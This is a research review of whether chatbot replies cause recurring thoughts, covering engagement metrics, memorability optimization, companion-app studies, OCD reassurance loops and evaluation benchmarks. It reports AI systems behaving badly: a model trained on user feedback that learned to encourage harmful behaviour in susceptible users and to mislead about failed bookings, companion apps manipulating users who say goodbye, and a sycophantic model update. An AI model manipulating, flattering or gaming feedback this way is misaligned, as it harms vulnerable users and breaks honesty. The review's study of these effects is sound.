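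Language models can write as many candidate lines as a company wants, and AI training routinely favours the better ones. Measuring which lines return to users' minds is the hard part. Asking users about a line reminds them of it, which could start the thought the company is trying to count. Some users may say yes to be agreeable. By the next day, a user may also have read dozens of other replies, and a vague answer could refer to any of them.

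Unlike a record company, a chatbot company can look for evidence of returning thoughts in its users' conversations. Users sometimes write that they have been thinking about something the chatbot said, and another model could search for such remarks. But the search would find only people who came back and mentioned the thought, and none of the studies cited here has tried it.

### What clicks, ratings and return visits miss

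Companies already record clicks, ratings, session length and return visits, and they can optimize for these without surveying users. All four are proxies for recurring thought, since a person may open an app every evening from habit and never think about it in between, or may lie awake over a reply and delete the app because of it.

Return visits probably go together with recurring thoughts when the user expects the chatbot to settle the matter, as with an unfinished story or a worry that it calmed last time, but not when the chatbot itself upset the user. Ratings are not much use because people usually give them within seconds of reading, before a thought has had time to return. Some companion apps prolong sessions by messaging users who try to leave, but session length covers only the time in the app, and a recurring thought does most of its harm afterwards.

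Suppose a new version of a reply makes 50 more readers per 1,000 think about it the next day. If 30 of them come back because of the thought and 20 stay away because of it, return visits rise by 10 per 1,000. If those numbers are reversed, return visits fall by 10, and the optimizer discards the version that caused more recurring thoughts. Training for engagement could therefore increase or reduce recurring thoughts. An accidental increase seems most likely for thoughts that draw people back, such as the worries of someone who uses a chatbot for reassurance.

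### How many readers a test takes

Measuring recurring thoughts directly takes a lot of readers. Say 20% of the people who read one version of a text report the next day that it came back to them, and researchers want to know whether another version raises this to 25%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of readers they need for each version is then roughly

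7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,091,

where 7.85 follows from the two error rates. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,094, or 2,188 people in all. The number is large because chance alone typically moves the share in a group of 100 by about four points, which could easily hide a five-point rise.

Roberts and colleagues tested 39 students in their experiment on unresolved problems. A well-funded laboratory could recruit 2,188 people online for one comparison, but testing fifty closing lines would take 54,700 people. A service with a million daily users could run that test in about a day, even if only one user in twenty answered the question. Those users might not be typical, but the company would still have a usable signal.

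Return visits can be measured without a survey, but they are a weaker signal of recurring thoughts. In the example above, 50 extra recurring thoughts per 1,000 readers led to only 10 extra visits. If half of users normally return, that is a rise from 50% to 51%, and detecting it takes about 39,000 users for each version. A laboratory could rarely recruit that many people, but a large company already records visits on that scale, so it has a practical reason to prefer the worse measure.

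Training also doesn't require certainty about any single text, because reinforcement learning can find patterns across many thousands of replies using one noisy result from each. The sample sizes are therefore a serious obstacle for a university but a minor one for a large service.

Text written for one person is harder to test. A text about one user's divorce can't be expected to have the same effect on 1,094 people. Testing two styles of text on that user alone, at one text a day, would take 2,188 days, or about six years, to detect the same five-point rise. To personalize successfully, an optimizer would have to learn from many users which kinds of text affect which kinds of people, then apply the pattern to someone new.

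Optimizing a model for recurring thoughts would be much easier if susceptible people could be identified. Suppose one reader in twenty is susceptible, and a new version raises their chance of a recurring thought from 20% to 80% but doesn't affect anyone else. The share of all readers who have the thought rises only from 20% to 23%, and detecting that difference takes about 2,900 readers per version. Testing only susceptible readers would take about ten per version.

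### Training that finds susceptible users

A model can learn to find such people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings generated by other language models that simulated the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings, and used the updated model for the next round.

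In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. The model had been through safety training and responded appropriately at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the users. The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, with background details implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving the other users sensible advice. It did so even when the background details did not mention gullibility.

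The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but a chatbot that booked tickets stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The experiment is good evidence that an optimizer can exploit a small minority of users once their reactions affect its score. It is weaker evidence about recurring thoughts, because the ratings came straight after the replies and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice. Real people who brood over a reply may not give feedback that favours it.

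Delay also makes optimization harder. If a report from the next day was clearly about one reply, a developer could treat it as a late rating of that reply and use much the same method. An effect that built up over a month of conversations would be more difficult to target. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not make the model significantly more harmful than training over one or two. However, they used a small model in 2024, and methods for training over long tasks have improved considerably since.

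### Persuasion and personalization

Persuasion is easier to optimize than recurring thought, because researchers can ask people's opinions immediately before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. In one method, a second model learned to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that reply. Training methods raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Personalization added less than one percentage point of opinion change.

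Personalization had a larger effect in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic details about the people it debated, such as age and political affiliation, they had about 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position than people who debated a human. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was not statistically significant.

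These results show that an optimizer can improve a chatbot's effect on real people when it has a good measure of that effect. They are weak evidence of how much personalization would add to recurring thoughts. People ruminate mostly about their own concerns, while an argument about taxes can use the same facts for everyone. A chatbot that someone has confided in for months would also know much more about them than their age and politics. Personalization may therefore matter more for rumination than for persuasion, but nobody has tested this with an optimizer.

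### Optimizing for memorability

The closest property researchers have optimized for is memorability, and phrasing has some influence on it. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) compared about 2,200 pairs of lines from roughly 1,000 film scripts. In each pair, the same character spoke both lines at nearly the same point in the film, and both had the same number of words, but IMDb users had listed only one as memorable. In about 60% of pairs, the memorable line used less common words, though its grammar was at least as ordinary. The memorable line also tended to be more general. In 64% of pairs, it had fewer words like "he" or "them", which tie a line to its scene.

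A line that fits many situations might come to mind involuntarily more often, because more things in daily life will remind people of it. But people may list a line because they enjoy quoting it, not because they can't stop thinking about it.

A distinctive meaning also does more than any other trait to make a sentence memorable over a few minutes, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. In one memory test, a sentence about using olive oil for tanning scored 0.98 out of 1 and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56, though neither seems likely to become an intrusive thought.

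Researchers have gone on to generate memorable material, starting with pictures. In *GANalyze*, Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019) used a program that predicts memorability to learn how to adjust an image generator to make its pictures more memorable. They then showed online participants a stream of the resulting pictures and asked them to press a key whenever one repeated. Participants recognized more pictures with each step toward memorability. The more memorable pictures tended to be brighter and to have larger, more central objects.

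Dang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Remembering*, built a loop that revises videos to raise their predicted memorability. A language model writes a prompt, a generator turns it into a five-second clip, and another model predicts how the clip would activate 200 regions of a viewer's brain. The system converts those predictions into a memorability score, and the language model uses the results to revise the prompt. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the clip that best combines a high score with faithfulness to the original request.

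Thirty people then watched a stream of clips and pressed a key when they recognized one. They recognized 85% of the optimized clips, compared with 77% of clips from a leading commercial generator instructed to make its videos memorable. The difference is probably real, but some of it could come from differences between the two generators. The repeats came later in the same session, so the test measured recognition over minutes rather than days.

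Other reported gains in memorability have not been tested on people. In *CogBlender*, Dang, He and colleagues (2026) gave an image generator an adjustable setting for memorability, but they checked it only with a program that predicts how memorable an image is. The 30 people in their user study rated the images' emotional effect, not their memorability.

The largest reported gain is for advertising scripts. In *Long-Term Ad Memorability*, SI, Singh and colleagues (2023) showed each of 1,749 participants 11 advertisements from a set of 2,205. One to three days later, participants picked out the brands they had seen from a list and described the advertisements. The researchers used the results to train a model called Henry to predict memorability. Henry scored about five million other advertisements, and the researchers used the high-scoring ones to train a model to write new ones. The new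 scripts scored 44% higher than the originals.

A version of Henry scored this gain, and people did not confirm it. The human judges only chose which script was better, and preferred the generated one about 60% of the time. SI and colleagues acknowledge that a true test would need another memory study, which they considered too costly. The 44% is an average of three gains: 89% for advertisements that were originally forgettable, 31% for middling ones and 12% for memorable ones. Replacing an unusually forgettable advertisement with an ordinary one would also produce a gain, so the 12% is a better guide to what optimization could add to text that is already memorable.

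In all these memory tests, researchers prompted people with a picture, a clip or a list of brands. *Image memorability depends on interference in memory* found that people still recognized memorable images better than forgettable ones after 24 hours, but this result doesn't show whether anyone thought of the images in between.

*Unsupervised Memorability Modeling from Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval Queries* (2025) uses data that come a little closer, from people trying to identify something they half remember. Presumably they thought of it without a researcher's prompting. But such requests leave out everyone who remembered the title, and a single request doesn't show how often the thought came back.

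### Sentences chosen for their effect on the brain

Researchers can also use language models to find text that produces a particular response in the brain. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They then used a language model to predict how strongly about 1.8 million other sentences would activate the brain regions that process language, and selected the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest.

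The predictions held up in three new people. Compared with ordinary sentences, those chosen to raise activity raised it by 86%, and those chosen to lower it lowered it by 98%. In four more people, who read the sentences in blocks of the same type, the increase was 13% and the decrease was 57%. So the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on the method.

The optimized sentences affected people who had no part in the optimization. However, the scans recorded the brain's response to reading, and the researchers did not test whether the sentences came back later. Many of the sentences that raised activity were odd or badly formed, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." They may have raised activity because they were harder to read.

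### Simulated readers

A developer could avoid much of the cost of human tests by using a language model to simulate readers. Simulated readers can answer a million questions overnight and never drop out of a study, but their answers may not match those of real readers.

Language models' ratings of how memorable a sentence is don't match human results unless the models have learned from such results. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to rate sentences whose memorability had been measured in earlier experiments. The ratings were essentially unrelated to the measurements. After the models were trained on 625 of the measured sentences, their predictions accounted for 45% to 49% of the variation in the rest. A simple formula based on distinctive meaning and properties of the words accounted for 32%.

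People are also poor judges of memorability. Their ratings of sentences have a correlation of only 0.24 with measured memorability, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. A model that imitated those ratings perfectly would still predict memorability badly. The models in this study were small or fairly old, and newer ones may predict better, but a developer would need results from human memory tests to find out.

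An optimizer can also exploit a predictor's mistakes. If a predictor overrates close-ups, the optimizer will produce close-ups whether or not people remember them. Dang and colleagues' video system may be a mild example. Its clips scored 0.91 on the measure it was optimizing, while unoptimized clips from the same generator scored 0.76. On an independent predictor, the optimized clips scored 0.87 and the unoptimized ones 0.85. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but much of the improvement seems to be specific to the system's own measure.

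Recurring thoughts pose an extra difficulty because they can depend on what happens between reading a text and reporting on it. In that time, a reader may argue with a partner, see something that brings the text to mind, or lie in bed with nothing else to think about. A language model playing that reader has none of these experiences, so it can only predict what a person would say the next day. None of the studies cited here has collected the reports it could learn from to make that prediction.

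A large company could probably collect the next-day reports. If 625 texts were enough for recurring thoughts, as they were for memorability, and each needed 100 readers, the company would need 62,500 reports. The result might still be disappointing, because the wording of a text may matter little compared with what is already on the reader's mind, just as melody has only a small effect on which songs become earworms.

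## What is known from chatbots in use

None of the chatbot studies cited here included a next-day question about whether a reply had come back to mind. Researchers have mostly measured how long people stay in a conversation with a chatbot, how often they return to it, and how attached to it they feel. These measures are only proxies for recurring thoughts.

### Staying in a conversation

The most reliable results concern the minute or two after a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond to a farewell. They first found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three collections of real chats included a farewell, and that people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to write one.

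The researchers then audited six popular apps, sending each 200 farewells from simulated users. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four messages as if it were a person chatting, then the researchers sent a standard goodbye and recorded the reply. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, pressing for an answer, carrying on as though the user hadn't said goodbye, and describing holding the user back by force.

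Across the six apps audited, 374 of 1,200 replies to farewells (31%) were manipulative. The abstract reports 37% of 1,200, but that percentage leaves out Flourish, a wellness app with no manipulative replies in 200. Rates on the other five apps ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The audit can't show where the tactics came from. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and on Character.ai users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from a role that a user wrote.

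Three preregistered experiments with more than 3,300 US adults tested the tactics' effects. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then had to send a farewell. The chatbot answered with a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. People who got the friendly goodbye stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who got a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

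The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement comes from these message counts. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone keeps writing after an ordinary goodbye. The hint extended conversations by less than a minute and a half, and the other tactics extended them by less than that.

Curiosity accounted for much of the hint's effect, and anger was associated with extra messages after every tactic, often sent to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving. Participants rated their feelings only after chatting, though, so some may have inferred their curiosity from having stayed. In the second experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship with the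 chatbot.

This fits Loewenstein's account of curiosity, in which people want an answer once they notice that they lack it. But users could get the answer within seconds by asking the chatbot. Those who left without asking may have wondered about it that evening, but De Freitas and colleagues did not contact people later, and nobody else seems to have measured thoughts after such a farewell.

The closest thing to a follow-up was unplanned. One participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit, and others joined in, calling theirs clingy or possessive and comparing it with people they had known. They evidently remembered the farewell long enough to write about it. But as with complaints about earworms, the people it annoyed were the most likely to post.

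The tactics can also drive users away. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the chatbot claimed to be hurt and 74 after it described using force. It was 43 after the hint, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. A company that tracked both engagement and departures would have reason to keep the hint and drop the upsetting messages, which seem more likely to trouble someone later.

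Users may not notice milder manipulative tactics. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. Participants readily spotted blatant cases, such as a chatbot posing as an authority, but they often missed flattery or took it for normal politeness. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or entertaining. Complaints would therefore be a poor measure of how often chatbots manipulate people, especially since manipulation is probably easier to spot in a written scenario than in one's own conversation.

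### Going back to the chatbot

Longer trials have tested whether a chatbot's manner makes people more attached to it. In the largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself, while the least was formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have a short conversation with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

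At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Attachment grew instead. People felt about six points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. The comparison seems strong for a six-point difference, but the random assignment makes it good evidence that a chatbot's manner causes some attachment. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve people's psychological and social health.

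This trial's reliance score comes close to measuring recurring thought. It included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and people who want that presumably think about the chatbot when they aren't using it. The warm versions raised reliance by less than three points. Talking about personal and emotional matters rather than politics raised it by nearly nine, and that gap widened over the month. However, the score also counted acting on the chatbot's advice and using its information, which people have more reason to do after discussing their own lives than after debating government policy. Wanting to discuss a problem is also not necessarily unpleasant.

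Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that longer use caused any of this. Few used it heavily. Use averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

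The researchers did randomly assign the topic and whether people typed or spoke. After adjusting for how much people used the chatbot, those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. This adjustment undoes part of the benefit of randomizing, because the assignment itself changed how long people talked. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists loneliness, time with other people, dependence and problematic use as the outcomes the researchers chose in advance. The list does not include rumination or worry.

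The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, particularly for companionship. People with heavier use at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The effect was tiny. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start had later well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through their continued use. The second survey measured use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so heavier users may instead have turned to the app after becoming isolated for other reasons.

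This selection problem affects nearly all the research on heavy users, because many people turn to chatbots when they are already distressed. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. Suppose chatbots have no effect on anxiety, and 200 of 1,000 people are anxious. If half of the anxious people and a tenth of the others talk to a chatbot every day, 100 of the 180 daily users are anxious. A survey would then find anxiety in 56% of daily users and 12% of everyone else, even though chatbots caused none of it.

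The actual links are sometimes much weaker than that. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, students who screened positive for anxiety scored a little higher on dependence, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for their backgrounds and studies. Dependence was not significantly linked to depression. The scales used to measure dependence may partly explain the weak links. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' scores on existing dependence scales did not match how dependent they said they were.

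### The reassurance loop

Some people go back to a chatbot because of a thought they can't settle. Suppose a man wonders whether he hit a cyclist on the drive home. He describes the drive to a chatbot, which replies that he would almost certainly have noticed. He relaxes. Twenty minutes later he remembers a bump he forgot to mention, and asks again. As with other compulsions, the relief makes him more likely to repeat the behavior, and he never finds out that the doubt would have faded without an answer.

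People sought reassurance from relatives and search engines long before chatbots existed. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain why a chatbot might be worse. It answers at once, sounds certain, fits its answer to the exact fear and takes little effort to consult. It will also answer the same question any number of times, whereas a relative eventually gets tired of answering and says so. The main behavioural treatment for OCD requires patients to leave a doubt unanswered for long enough to learn that the feared outcome doesn't follow, and a chatbot's ready answers could prevent them from learning this.

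This theory is plausible, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this learning. Their account implies that the effect should vary between products, since a model that hedges more gives less certainty. *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar argument by the clinical psychologist Javad Abbasi Jondani, who developed it partly by talking to chatbots as if he had various psychological difficulties. He also says that his argument has yet to be tested empirically.

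If the theory is right, accurate, kind answers would be enough to keep a thought going if the chatbot kept giving them, even if nothing in the text was clever or disturbing. This differs from a sentence that sticks in most readers' minds, because the doubt usually comes from the user. But training for engagement could accidentally do harm this way, because a user who asks the same question thirty times in an evening looks very satisfied in the company's data.

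Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, looked for signs of the loop in 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. She classed 35 as describing obsessions related to AI, 31 as describing compulsions, and 38 as other discussion, with some posts in more than one group. She found the posts by searching for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and classified them all herself, so the numbers don't show how common such obsessions or compulsions are among people with OCD or other users.

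Most of the examples she gives of the 35 obsessions are fears about AI as a subject. In 16 of the posts, people had existential fears, such as AI destroying the world. Others feared being falsely accused of using AI for their coursework. Someone could have these fears without ever using a chatbot, so they show that AI has become a theme of obsessions, as contamination is, but not that chatbots' replies cause them.

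The compulsions are more relevant. People asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed to them or had them make decisions. One person wrote that their friends probably thought they had improved, when they had only started sending their worries to ChatGPT. Another said that Google gives reassurance too, but ChatGPT goes into the specifics, which makes it hard to stop.

In a few posts, the recurring thought seems to have started with the AI's output. One person said they get stuck on upsetting things that chatbots mention and keep asking about them. Another said that the AI answers in web searches sometimes set off a new obsession. These accounts are among the closest matches in the chatbot literature to the claim, but they are unverified and come from people who already had OCD symptoms.

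Recommendation algorithms can apparently have the same effect. In *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, a person with OCD described starting to see videos about one of their favourite foods, including one about a patient who ate a lot of it and developed liver disease. The person had spent hours every day since then researching diet and health. This resembles the middle version of the claim, because an algorithm chose the content and the thought lasted. But someone with health-related obsessions might have fixated on another illness that week if they hadn't seen the video.

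The order of events is just as unclear in Prospect's *Why I should never have used ChatGPT as an OCD therapist* (2025), a first-person account. The writer turned to ChatGPT during a panic attack, found it calming, and went back whenever things were bad over the next few weeks. One question about low mood led to an hour's conversation. Later, the chatbot kept recommending a drastic life choice that the writer didn't want to make, which brought on another crisis. The writer concluded that the chatbot had been enabling rumination. That may be true, but things had been getting worse for weeks before the first conversation.

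### Health anxiety

The most detailed account of a loop concerns George Mallon, a 46-year-old from Liverpool, and mentions no history of OCD. Heal Security's *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral* reprints the account, a 2026 article from *The Atlantic* by Sage Lazzaro, who interviewed him. A routine blood test suggested that he might have blood cancer. While he waited for further tests, he talked to ChatGPT for more than 100 hours in ten days, by his estimate. The tests showed that he didn't have cancer, but he went on asking it about every sensation in his body for months, and had scans of his head, neck and spine.

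The blood test started Mallon's worry, not the chatbot, and such news would keep most people awake. But his worry continued after the good news. He blames ChatGPT for that, and the theory of the reassurance loop would support him. However, some people develop lasting health anxiety after a cancer scare without using a chatbot, and nobody can say how he would have fared without one. Four therapists told Lazzaro that they were seeing clients use chatbots for repeated reassurance. Their accounts make the pattern more credible, though therapists don't see the people who stopped worrying after a chatbot reassured them once.

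Lazzaro also told ChatGPT to limit how much she could ask about her health. It acknowledged the limit but kept answering. In one exchange about an invented worry, it moved within minutes from suggesting a doctor to explaining which organs fail in septic shock, and it ended every reply by inviting her to continue. This was one journalist's informal test, but it suggests how a chatbot could add new fears to the one a person brought.

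It also flattered her throughout, which was a familiar problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Short-term feedback was also misleading in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where people's first impressions of the warm models overstated how much they would like them a month later. An over-agreeable model could feed a reassurance loop by soothing the user on demand or by agreeing that the fear is reasonable.

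The withdrawn update is good evidence that training on approval can change a widely used model in ways its developer didn't intend. Nobody measured recurring thoughts at the time, so it isn't evidence about them. GPT-4o itself stayed in use after the update was withdrawn, though OpenAI has since retired it. According to Heal Security, seven lawsuits filed at the same time allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users engaged and foster emotional reliance.

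Landymore's *ChatGPT Is Sending People Into Obsessive Spirals of Hypochondria* retells Mallon's story from *The Atlantic*, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. Its headline states as fact what the original reports as one man's belief. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* is more cautious, noting that no direct evidence yet establishes that generative AI causes cyberchondria, the anxiety that builds as people keep looking up symptoms online.

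### Health records and reports of harm

Medical records avoid some of the problems of news stories, because doctors and nurses write them for other purposes. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues searched the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found mentions in the notes of 126 patients. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* reports that 38 of them appeared to have come to harm.

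Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients. Fewer than five had obsessions or compulsions as the main problem, and the same was true of anxiety and of depression. The study, which people often cite as evidence that chatbots harm patients, therefore contains very few cases of compulsive rumination or intrusive thoughts. It also has no comparison group, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that chatbots caused these problems.

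The 38 patients are 0.07% of those screened, but that is not an estimate of how many were harmed, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and notes would mention them only if the subject came up. In *New research*, a press release from Aarhus University, Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. He may be right, but the records would also miss patients who benefited, for the same reason. The notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

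*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a later collection of 185 reports of harm, found compulsive use in 24 cases (13%) and lost sleep in 29. It defined compulsive use as impaired control over use, combined with either putting the chatbot before other activities or continuing despite recognized harm. That is closer to addiction than to a compulsion in OCD, which relieves the distress of an obsession. People who wrote about themselves reported compulsive use in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for those who wrote about someone else. Relatives may not see it, in which case second-hand reports would miss much of what goes on in a user's mind. Since every report concerned harm, the percentages can't be applied to users in general.

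### Users who say that chatbots help

Many people find that chatbots calm them down. One poster in Barkhuff's sample wrote that reassurance from AI always gets them out of a spiral, though they expected this to be an unpopular view. Another said that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, so at least some versions of the model can interrupt the loop of reassurance-seeking. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most users considered chatbots helpful for their mental health, and bad experiences were uncommon.

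The first poster's account would not reassure psychologists who treat health anxiety, because relief is part of the loop. Right after the conversation, a person in the loop and a person who has put a worry to rest would both say that it had helped. They differ in whether the worry is back the next day. The survey is therefore weak evidence against the loop, although it does suggest that most people don't find chatbots distressing.

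Trials provide somewhat better evidence of benefit. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* cites evaluations suggesting that Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots built for mental health, can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. It describes the evidence as preliminary, and Østergaard says in the Aarhus press release that the trials so far have not impressed him. Results for chatbots that deliver therapy exercises also may not apply to a general assistant that will talk about anything for hours. But they do count against the idea that chatbot conversations tend to make people dwell on their troubles.

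### Thinking about it afterwards

Very few studies have examined rumination itself in chatbot users. One of them, *Moodie* (2026), describes a small trial in which people used either a chatbot designed to help with the fear of missing out or an ordinary one based on GPT-4o. After a week, both groups reported ruminating less, by similar amounts. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the conversations. People often join such studies when they feel worse than usual and then recover anyway.

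A trial of only about twenty people also couldn't rule out the middle version of the claim. If one user in twenty had lain awake over a reply, that would have been a single participant, whose bad week wouldn't show in the average. Among the 981 people in the trial by Fang and colleagues, it would have been about 49, enough to notice if the researchers had asked a question or two about what was on people's minds between conversations.

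Chat records can't replace asking that question. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) looked for rumination in the messages that students sent to an AI wellbeing coach. In one example, a student couldn't stop thinking about an interview that had gone badly, and this was interfering with their studies. A company that searched its conversations for recurring thoughts would find many messages like this one, about thoughts the chatbot had not caused.

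## How to test a model for this effect

AI companies and outside researchers test models for manipulative design, emotional reliance and harmful manipulation. Most of these tests examine only what a model writes. Those that involve people tend to stop when the conversation ends, so they would miss a reply that comes back into someone's mind the next day.

### What current tests cover

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test chatbots for six dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. One pattern, user retention, covers replies meant to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. Language models rated the replies of 14 models and flagged user retention in 77% of the relevant conversations, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The tested models are now old, and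 the prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. No users took part, so the benchmark can't show whether people notice such tactics or how they interpret them, as Shi and colleagues point out.

Two other benchmarks concern companionship. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) sent 368 prompts to four models and sorted the replies by whether they reinforced companionship, kept a boundary or were neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models. *CompanionBench* (2026) is interactive and tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom.

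*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for new models. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test in which a grading model checks whether replies break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also lists mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. Such tests could catch a chatbot that begs a user not to leave, but they would probably miss an innocent-looking sentence that keeps someone awake thinking about it.

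Google DeepMind has run the largest of these tests on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Others read one-sided information cards. In the same session, the researchers recorded changes in belief and whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of their payment. They did not test companionship or mental health.

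One of their results suggests that a model's replies alone are an unreliable measure of its effect on people. In the policy conversations, telling the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to what people believed or did. The same could easily be true of recurring thoughts, which might be no more common after talking to a model that uses more of these tactics.

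The closest existing measure of thoughts after a chat is one questionnaire item in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Each week, participants rated how far they agreed that thoughts related to the chatbot constantly lingered in their minds. But the researchers averaged this rating with ten other items, such as lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down, to get a score for problematic use. The item also covers thoughts about the chatbot in general, so someone looking forward to the next chat and someone unable to stop thinking about an upsetting remark could give the same answer.

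*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviews at least seven questionnaires of this type, several of which cover preoccupation. Many use items borrowed from scales for smartphone or social media addiction. Vasiliu warns that researchers may then find "addiction" partly because they assumed it when they chose the questions.

### A study that would measure it

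A direct test would need to randomly assign people to three groups: one that talks to a model tuned for engagement, one that talks to the same model without the tuning, and one that reads human-written text on the same subject. If thoughts return more often in the first group than in the second, the tuning is responsible. The third group helps to show whether either model has an effect that a good magazine article doesn't. That comparison is less clean because an article isn't interactive, but matching the time people spend would help.

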